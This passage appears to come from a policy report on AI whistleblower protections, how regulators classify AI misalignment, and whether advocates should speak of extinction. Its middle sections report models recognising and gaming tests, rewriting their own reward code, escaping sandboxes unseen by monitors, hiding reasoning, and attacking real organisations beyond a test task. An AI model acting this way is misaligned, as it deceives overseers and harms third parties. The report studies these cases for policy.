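Maya has the easiest case in California because her report is about a company's honesty, so she does not need to know whether the model is dangerous. The company might answer that it lawfully withheld the result to protect a trade secret, but it would have to describe and justify the redaction. Maya needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules. Her position under the federal bill is less certain because the bill covers violations of federal law, and she relies on a California rule. AIWI therefore wants Congress to add violations of state AI laws to the bill.

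Tom's protection under SB 53 depends on his job. If he works on the safety team, he still has to connect a harmless escape to a foreseeable incident large enough to meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. If he works in another department, he has to report a violation, which a harmless escape usually isn't. The federal bill would suit him better because it sets no numerical threshold for harm. In Europe, the company could argue that the AI Act does not apply to internal testing, which lawyers and the Commission disputed after the Hugging Face attack. Tom would only have to show that his reading of the Act was reasonable, not that it was correct.

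Ruth describes by far the greatest harm and has the least protection. Extinction would exceed the 50-death threshold, but both American texts also require a specific danger. American courts have long applied the same phrase to federal employees, and they consider how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm is. The dispute among experts would therefore still matter, though less, because Ruth would have to show that her fear was reasonable and specific. She could strengthen her case by adding that her company was training a model to improve itself and that its monitoring had failed twice that month. She might also be better protected if she worked in an Irish office and could persuade a tribunal that the danger was likely.

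The pattern encourages staff to reword their own fears in language that officials recognize. A lawyer advising Ruth would tell her to leave out extinction, or at least to mention it only after the failed monitoring.

### Trade secrets, vague tests and missing categories

Companies worry that whistleblowers will reveal trade secrets, and a description of how a model escaped might well contain some. SB 53 reduces this risk by directing reports to officials and insiders rather than the press. It exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and the attorney general must "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing one on. A 2016 federal law also gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials when reporting a suspected violation of law. Tom might not have that immunity, because the danger he reported may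 not have broken any law.

These safeguards answer most of the companies' objection, but they leave everyone else worse off, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who takes a warning to a newspaper after officials fail to act on it. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which could matter for secret military work.

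Vague tests can leave an employer unsure whom it can safely discipline and an employee unsure whether a danger is catastrophic enough to report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 seems to treat a risk of 49 deaths as too small, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Defenders of SB 53 can reply that an employee needs only reasonable cause, not an exact forecast, but that should reassure a senior researcher with a lawyer more than a new graduate whose visa depends on the job.

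SB 53's list of dangers is also incomplete. It includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight but not one that a person directs, however many people the attack might kill. Employees can still report violations of SB 53 whatever kind of catastrophe is involved, and a list keeps officials from being overwhelmed by complaints about matters such as biased chatbots. But Grassley's bill also excludes trivial complaints, by requiring a substantial and specific danger, and that requirement doesn't depend on predicting every way that AI might cause a disaster.

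### Early use and effect on policy

The first widely reported accusation under SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, which claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

The best-known retaliation case relies on older law because SB 53 had not yet taken effect when the employee lost his job. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued in June 2026, claiming the company had fired him after he repeatedly warned its leaders about discrimination and public safety risks from its chatbot Grok (Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026)). He lost his job in September 2025, days before he planned to present his findings to company leaders, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*.

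California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, responded to the Hugging Face attack by serving a subpoena on OpenAI in September (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)) and suing the company in November. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). Since employees' reports are confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell whether one helped Bonta. From 2027 he must give legislators an anonymised summary of such reports every year.

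Some OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble in May, two months before the same attack. If one of them had made a protected report to the attorney general then, his office could have started asking questions before the attack. Such reports are especially important under laws that rely on companies to describe their own precautions, because a regulator who reads only the published documents may never discover that they are false.

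But the Institute for Law & AI doubts that officials could do much with a warning about a danger that breaks no law. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene, the state's emergency office cannot force a company to change course, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. SB 53 creates an enforceable duty, the highest degree of uptake, but that duty is not to retaliate against the whistleblower. A developer could update Tom every month, continue to train the model and still comply fully.

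Public warnings can have more influence. Jacob Coxon warned about extinction when he resigned from Anthropic, and his warning helped start the Senate negotiations over an AI safety bill. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would protect the job of an employee who gave the same warning to a journalist.

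## Misalignment described as misuse, malfunction or unreliability

An official who receives a warning about misalignment has to decide what kind of problem it is. Most safety frameworks have three categories: misuse, in which someone uses an AI system to do harm; malfunction, in which the system fails without anyone intending harm; and unreliability, in which it makes too many mistakes. Misalignment has something in common with all three, so an official could choose any of them without being obviously wrong. The choice matters because each category has its own standard remedy.

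Content drift is a gradual change in what a term covers as it passes from advocates to officials and from one text to the next. Listing misalignment with problems that all call for a different remedy is enough to cause it, even if nobody argues that misalignment is unimportant.

### Misuse: keeping out the wrong people

The usual remedies for misuse are to vet customers, limit access and train models to refuse dangerous requests. Vetting and access limits, like the security precautions against hostile users, do little about a misaligned model. Refusal training doesn't help either, because nobody has made a dangerous request for the model to refuse.

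The people with the widest access are usually the developer's own staff, and customer checks do nothing about internal use. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models' misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through outside customers.

### Malfunction: testing and repair

Engineers deal with a malfunction by testing the product, finding the fault, correcting it and testing again. This works if the product behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because the company had programmed them to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to.

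Recent models often note that they may be in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an earlier case where Apollo Research concluded that its tests of Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of alignment, because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

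Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found that awareness of being tested had influenced a real choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company barely estimated how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily cheat in it, but one that behaves better when it suspects a test would look safer than it is, and nobody outside the company can tell from these figures how large the effect was.

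Attempts to repair a model can also fail. Uuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. A few models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in fewer than 1 percent of attempts, but further training against cheating and harmful behaviour did not eliminate it.

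### Unreliability: low average error rates

Reliability engineers accept that any system sometimes fails, so they measure how often and add backups until the rate is low enough. This works well for random failures. If two independent checkers each miss one fraudulent payment in 100, both will miss the same payment only once in 10,000. But if both checkers are copies of the same misaligned model, they might both approve the same fraudulent payment on purpose, and the second check would add nothing.

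Low error rates can also be misleading when a model is in heavy use. A laboratory that runs 10,000 tests and sees no dangerous behaviour can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that still allows up to 30,000 dangerous acts a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which would be false for a system that behaved safely until it had a good opportunity to do harm.

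The choice of what to count makes a large difference too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth break-in to the three that the company had disclosed in July. The first search had missed it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which works out at one break-in per 120 million transcripts. But most of those transcripts came from work in which the model had little chance to break into anything. In the original search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have reached the internet, the rate was one in 47,000. (In all four cases the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation, so none is clear evidence of a deliberate attack on a real organisation.)

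An average also doesn't show how serious each failure is. In one AISI test that a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve, the model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's testing systems. A table of error rates would count that the same as copying an answer. AISI also treats its measured rates of cheating by models as minimum estimates, because its monitor may miss some attempts.

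### Can monitoring replace testing?

If tests cannot show how a model will behave, its developer can still monitor it in use. Companies often use a second AI model to check the first one's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies separately as things a monitor should detect. Unlike a mistake, which may be visible in a single answer, a strategy may consist of many steps that each look harmless.

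AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to examine how better AI might weaken this kind of oversight. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

The Chinese news site ifeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has nothing to read in such cases. The site also reports that recent models were better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands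 of words.

AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

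These tests measured what models can do when asked to, with their usual safeguards off. They do not show that a model would try to escape on its own, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. But a regulator who accepts monitoring in place of reliable tests is relying on a safeguard that is getting weaker.

### Loss of control in official lists

The International AI Safety Report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, where the only other entry in the 2026 edition is "reliability challenges". This makes sense in that nobody intends the harm, but a misaligned system may have no defect to repair and be working exactly as its training shaped it to.

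The report's discussion of loss of control covers deception and resistance to oversight in detail, so these points are lost mainly when someone uses the headings without the text. An official who copies the heading "malfunctions" into an action plan, for example, will probably list testing and repair as the response.

The *Singapore Consensus* has a similar gap between label and content. It came out of a meeting organised by Singapore's government, in which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part. Its subtitle refers to a "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem", but the text discusses AI that undermines human control, calls for "clear, operationalizable red lines" and mentions fears that AI agents could become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". It includes a subsection on loss of control under risk assessment and a separate chapter on controlling highly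 capable systems.

The label affects the summary for policymakers more. Loss of control comes last of seven areas, after topics such as child safety and consumer protection. In the area on AI agents, the *Singapore Consensus* describes poor reliability as an obstacle to adoption and calls progress on reliability "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". That is true of an agent that books the wrong flight, but if the worry is that agents have too much freedom to act, making businesses confident enough to give them more freedom could increase the danger.

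American standards work has moved further from the original concern. In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework that treats being "valid and reliable" as the basis of trustworthy AI. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. A misaligned system that was waiting for an opportunity would meet this definition.

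That October, Joe Biden's executive order gave NIST a chance to go further by including the ability to evade human control through deception in its definition of a dual-use foundation model. In July 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute published draft guidance titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which used the order's term for the models but dealt with people who deliberately misuse them. Uuk and colleagues note that the institute, since renamed, concentrates on weapons and cybersecurity, while its South Korean counterpart includes loss of control in its mandate. In less than two years, an example of AI evading its makers had fallen outside the guidance's main subject, and nobody had needed to reject it publicly.

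### One incident under three headings

The July 2026 incident in AISI's own tests could be classed as misuse, malfunction or unreliability. AISI had asked Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Its worst action was an attempt to get malicious code into a real software project.

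An investigator looking for misuse would find very little, because AISI was an authorised tester with a legitimate task and nobody had asked the model to attack a stranger. Anthropic could respond by giving fewer testers access to models without safeguards, but outsiders would then know less about how such models behave.

Treating the incident as a malfunction led to useful work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. By October it could resume most of the paused tests. But AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, so no safety barrier had failed in the ordinary sense, and the improvements did not change the model. Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*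 (2026) similarly argues that AI companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind.

Describing the incident as unreliability turns it into a 21 percent failure rate that the developer has to reduce. Newer models had a lower rate, which could be due to better training or to the models realising they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

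AISI also investigated the incident as a failure of alignment, which AISI (2026) describes as a separate question from how to secure the tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and questioned Mythos 5 about what it was allowed to do. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results. The other three approaches would not have required anyone to look for this behaviour.

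| Heading | Resulting duty | When the case can be closed |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Check who has access to models without safeguards | As soon as it is clear that AISI was authorised |
| Malfunction | Pause testing, secure the environment and resume | When the new barriers work |
| Unreliability | Measure the failure rate and reduce it | When the rate falls below an agreed limit |
| Misalignment | Find out why the model attacked, and check other models | When someone can explain the behaviour and show that it has stopped outside tests too |

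The last duty is by far the hardest to fulfil, and a company might never manage it. Companies and regulators therefore have a reason to prefer one of the other headings, even if they accept that the danger is real.

### Can hazard analysis handle misalignment?

Some safety engineers would find this account of malfunction too narrow. They have analysed for decades how people lose control of complicated systems, including systems with no broken parts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025) applies one of their methods to AI.

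The method treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, such as a human operator, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, which can include human extinction, and then draw the whole system of commands and feedback. Next they look for commands that are dangerous because they are missing, unnecessary or badly timed, or because they last too long or end too soon, and work out what could cause each one. An accident can happen even if every part does what its designers intended.

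Misalignment fits this method surprisingly well. In one of the paper's scenarios, operators have a kill switch for an AI system that has goals its designer didn't intend and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. This is essentially the instrumental convergence argument, presented as an engineering table. The researchers also point out that the method already deals with people, who can also be deceptive, and with chief executives who control organisations far more capable than they are. They accept that an AI system might deceive faster and on a much larger scale than people do.

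But the paper does not claim to have solved the problem. It covers only one simple arrangement, a human controlling a process that contains AI, while the system is operating. It leaves out training, groups of AI agents and systems that improve themselves. It does not address alignment, and it leaves open whether the method would work for superintelligence. An analyst could use the method to discover that a kill switch might fail, but would still need to find one that worked.

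The researchers suggest that the analysis could show designers that a system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it. That would be very valuable, but not building a system goes far beyond the usual remedy for a malfunction, and somebody would need the authority to enforce that decision.

### Keeping misalignment separate despite weak evidence

Uuk and colleagues recommend that regulators keep separate frameworks for misuse and loss of control, because misuse comes from outside the system and loss of control from within. They recommend this even though they rated the evidence for loss of control as only "weakly plausible". The two positions are compatible, since the strength of the evidence affects how much money a regulator should spend, and the cause of the danger determines what to spend it on. Some spending can serve both purposes, since a test of whether a model can copy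 itself or persuade people is useful whether the danger comes from a criminal or from the model.

The researchers rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would hold in real use. Three of them scored every study separately, and the majority score stood. One "insufficient" score made a finding "speculative", however good the rest of the study was. Some of the 19 studies covered several properties, so there were 25 ratings. Only one finding reached the highest level of confidence, and it was evidence against models understanding their own situation.

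The ratings depend heavily on how strict the raters are. With stricter scoring, strategic deception would be the only property still rated weakly plausible. With more generous scoring, deception and the ability to act independently would both become "highly plausible". The raters could also see AI-written criticisms of the studies, so their scores were not completely independent. They favoured influential studies, which probably made the evidence look stronger than it was. They also excluded the gradual handover of decisions to AI, which many other definitions of loss of control include.

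The finding about self-awareness is now the most outdated, because by December 2026 AISI had a model that suspected an alignment test almost every time. Recognising a test is only part of what Uuk and colleagues mean by situational awareness, but it is the part that matters most to a regulator who relies on testing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, for example, treats misalignment as a separate category of threat. It deals separately with misalignment that the company knows about, misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and severe misalignment that nobody has detected. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

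The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's own account. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. A low error rate would not have shown that limited capability was the main reason, which matters a great deal for the next, more capable model.

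## Saying extinction plainly or using official terms

Anthropic and METR discuss catastrophic misalignment by name in technical reports that few voters will read. People who fear extinction from AI disagree about whether to be as direct with politicians and the public. Some tell lawmakers outright that AI could kill everyone. Others start with job losses, children's safety or a term officials already use, and hope the resulting rules will also reduce the risk of extinction.

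The two approaches often target different people. To mobilise the public, a campaign needs large numbers of voters to care enough to sign petitions and write to their representatives. Official recognition depends on a much smaller number of legislators and civil servants. A message that works well with one audience may work badly with the other.

### The case for starting with nearer harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that politicians act on issues voters rank highly, and that without public pressure the technology lobby will probably get its way. They think warnings about extinction cannot create this pressure, for three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a story of AI improving itself faster and faster sounds unrealistic. Finally, they struggle to engage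 with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a chatbot harming a teenager, but has no experience to compare with an AI takeover.

Google search trends seem to fit this account. Searches for "AI extinction" rose when the Center for AI Safety published its 2023 statement, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

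The other half of the argument is that officials can use rules made for one purpose to serve another. A legislature shocked by such a death might require testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators would then have staff and powers they could later use against catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security gradually became a single cause called "the environment". They accept that this might not happen, and that a campaign about children could lead only to age limits on chatbots.

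The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines left out the word "extinction" because of a similar judgement about heads of state.

The laws passed since 2025 partly support this argument. New York and Illinois quickly built on California's translated law, and Illinois strengthened it with audits. But they also copied its weaknesses, and the FRONTIER Act would override much of what the three states have built. The eight states that sued OpenAI over harm to teenagers are a better example because they later demanded limits on self-improving AI, though no court has yet granted that demand.

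### The case for saying extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ControlAI and PauseAI all want advocates to tell lawmakers about extinction. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners are very good at noticing embarrassment, so an advocate who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone teaches them to treat the belief as shameful.

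Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any guest said was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might start to wipe out humanity in as little as three years.

He also thinks that modest requests make a serious warning less believable. He asks why campaigners who really expected everyone to die would propose a bill about annual reports. Listeners may conclude that the campaigners want something else, such as an advantage for established companies.

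Soares's main example is SB 1047, whose drafters he had advised to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, one drafter concluded that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares pointed instead to politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance, who were attacking AI regulation as a gift to China or to big technology firms. He took this to mean they had never understood that the danger was extinction. He admits that the episode fits both his view and the drafter's. He unfairly describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, when the June 2024 draft would have required a way to shut models down and banned some releases. Governor Newsom's stated reasons for the veto had nothing to do with talk of extinction.

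Soares's other evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they asked for an endorsement, five praised it strongly. That is impressive for such a blunt book, but seven is a tiny sample, and most of the elected officials and AI workers they approached declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private but would not do so publicly, so it had evidently persuaded them of something, though not enough for them to take a political risk.

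### Which remedy each message leads to

The strongest argument for plain speech may be that milder words hide the remedy. Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that shows how far-reaching that remedy could be. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would:

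- ban training runs above 10^24 operations, the limit that Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24
- restrict research that makes AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify
- allow more than 16 of the most advanced chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in one place only if inspectors monitor the site.

Some well-known models had already exceeded the upper limit by 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful technology and America's lead, and that the political will for it does not exist. They think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify these losses, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

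Concern about misleading advertising would not lead a legislator to this treaty. But Scher and colleagues note that a halt would also reduce mass unemployment, misuse and the risk of war, so someone could support it without fearing misalignment.

ControlAI applies the argument strictly. In the United States it refuses to support policies that do not address extinction from superintelligence, and gives moratoriums on AI data centres as an example. PauseAI is more flexible. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of its conference and lobbying, its volunteers asked Congress for a treaty with China to halt frontier AI and for public statements on extinction. They also asked Congress to support Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, which is written mostly in official language.

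The superintelligence statement of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute and signed by tens of thousands of people, took a middle course. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done "safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in". The introduction mentions extinction, but only at the end of a list that includes economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom. The 2023 statement named the danger but proposed no remedy, while this one proposes a ban and gives extinction less prominence. People worried about their jobs can therefore support it alongside people worried about extinction. It still implies that no known method makes superintelligence safe, because the ban would last until one was found.

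### A message test with 1,063 Americans

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which warnings would make people more likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling.

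This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, because many respondents would call every message important on an ordinary rating scale. A message scores well if people often pick it as the best and seldom as the worst, and it scores zero if they pick it as best and worst equally often.

Jobs was the theme that scored best and children came second, with very consistent scores for all three messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk had the lowest average score. The paper's summary calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

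The test is good evidence that a campaign placing one advertisement in October 2025 should not have chosen extinction as its theme, but much weaker evidence that extinction warnings do not work at all. Because every question required one message to lose, some theme would have come last even if all six had been highly persuasive. Nobody saw a neutral message for comparison, so the scores cannot show whether the extinction messages made people more willing to act, made them less willing or had no effect.

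The results also depend on a few sentences. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about a user whose AI therapist "made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average rises to zero. Extinction might also have scored better or worse with a different writer.

People's predictions about themselves may be wrong too. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most popular theme might therefore worry many workers but lead few of them to write to Congress.

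Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their psychological explanations come from research on other subjects and that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion although it dealt with mass death. They reply that viewers already knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If so, people's reactions depend partly on what has already happened, and the survey took place nine months before the Hugging Face attack.

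### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms, as is commonly feared. Their three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, used news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

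This experiment tests cause and effect better than a poll because participants were randomly assigned the headlines they saw. It counters the worry that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, but only for ordinary readers' opinions. A legislature can still be distracted, since a committee that spends its one AI hearing on superintelligence cannot spend those hours on surveillance. Participants were also much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe, which is consistent with the message test.

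Polls from autumn 2026 suggest that the public does not dismiss the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Our World in Data reports that 73 percent of respondents in a September Quinnipiac University poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly.

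People can tell a pollster they are concerned about an issue without treating it as a priority. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. They describe concern about losing control of AI as steady at around 60 percent in various polls, but their own respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The Quinnipiac figure also combines people who are very concerned with those who are only somewhat concerned. It comes from the month Coxon resigned and followed the summer's escapes, so it cannot show whether campaigners' wording affected the result.

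The message test and the polls are compatible. Most people will say that AI might threaten humanity, but they find other reasons to act more compelling. Those other reasons matter more for a mass campaign. A lobbyist trying to persuade a nervous legislator might reasonably care more that most people see a possible threat, because it means few voters will think the legislator mad for mentioning extinction.

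### ControlAI's record with British lawmakers

Lobbying tests plain speech on officials more directly. When ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024, people told it that lawmakers would never support such a strongly worded statement. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026), the statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, with 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About half of the briefed politicians who were not already supporters signed, up from one in three a year earlier.

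ControlAI achieved this with a staff of about three, mostly by writing to strangers. lgonza compares it with Zero Hour, a climate campaign that recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year on a much more familiar subject. ControlAI's rate was about 94 a year. The analysis comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest.

ControlAI advises against opening a briefing with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask how, and a campaigner has little authority to answer. Its staff instead show the 2023 extinction statement and its list of signatories, so that the claim comes from Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies. One parliamentary staffer objected that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian thought a company's board would stop anything too dangerous, since "that is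 what boards are for".

The statement that politicians sign has a similar structure. It begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads consider preventing extinction a priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees. It then says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) describes the supporters as a coalition that recognises superintelligence "as a national security threat". Even ControlAI, the group best known for plain speech, therefore also uses an official term. Lawmakers have signed a text that mentions extinction, but the record doesn't show which part of it persuaded them.

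ControlAI could test the effect of the word "extinction" by asking half of the lawmakers it meets to sign its present statement and the other half to sign a version about national security alone. Without such a comparison, nobody knows whether the word gained signatures, lost them or made no difference. Politicians who accept a meeting are also probably more sympathetic than average.

The campaign has produced two debates in the House of Lords and helped bring about Alex Sobel's amendment on shutting down data centres. The government rejected a kill switch that September, so the campaign has not yet won an enforceable duty. Signatures from backbenchers may not be enough. Official records list at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. By contrast, Friends of the Earth collected 412 MPs'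 signatures for its climate campaign, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. But hundreds of thousands of people had helped pressure those MPs, and most of the public had already heard of climate change.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This blunt warning reached far more people than a briefing could. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as adding that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Coxon, who had heard both the public and private versions, was accusing them of rewording the risk to make it more acceptable.

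Colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science research, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet. Another researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.

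Two days later, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that it left people alarmed without telling them what to do.

Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that other people had said similar things before. Coxon's personal sacrifice may have helped people believe him. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to leave, which is hard to explain as marketing. But Daniel Kokotajlo had also put his OpenAI shares at risk, and the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter he signed mentioned extinction too. That letter led to draft laws on whistleblowing but no comparable alarm in Congress.

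The main difference between 2024 and 2026 was probably the summer's break-ins by AI agents. This weakens both the claim that plain speech works whenever someone is brave enough to try it and the conclusion that the public cannot take in a warning about extinction. Respondents to the message test read isolated sentences, whereas readers of Coxon's post saw a named researcher resign and his former colleagues confirm what he said.

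### The response in Congress

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action within three days. *‘AI could kill all humans’* (Reuters, 2026) found that the reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff because it included lawmakers who seldom took part in the debate. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Ted Cruz, whose attack on AI regulation Soares had used as evidence in 2025, went on television to discuss a law on AI's "catastrophic risks".

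Some members reacted against the warning. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This is the best direct evidence that extinction talk puts officials off, although it comes from a single lawmaker. But an official can evidently reject the extinction claim and still support a response to it, since the same Democrat agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save staff time.

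Republican leaders were more dismissive. House Speaker Mike Johnson said fears that AI would wipe out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. Donald Trump called the issue a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The retiring Republican senator Thom Tillis disagreed with that word but also wanted the industry to take the lead.

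Milder language probably would not have changed Trump's mind, although its supporters could say that Coxon had given him an easy target. His administration had already refused to sign even the vague Paris statement of 2025. Johnson mainly argued that a moratorium would give China the lead, and he could have made the same argument against a bill about national security.

### What Congress was already doing

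Most of the proposals that members promoted after Coxon's post were older than the post.

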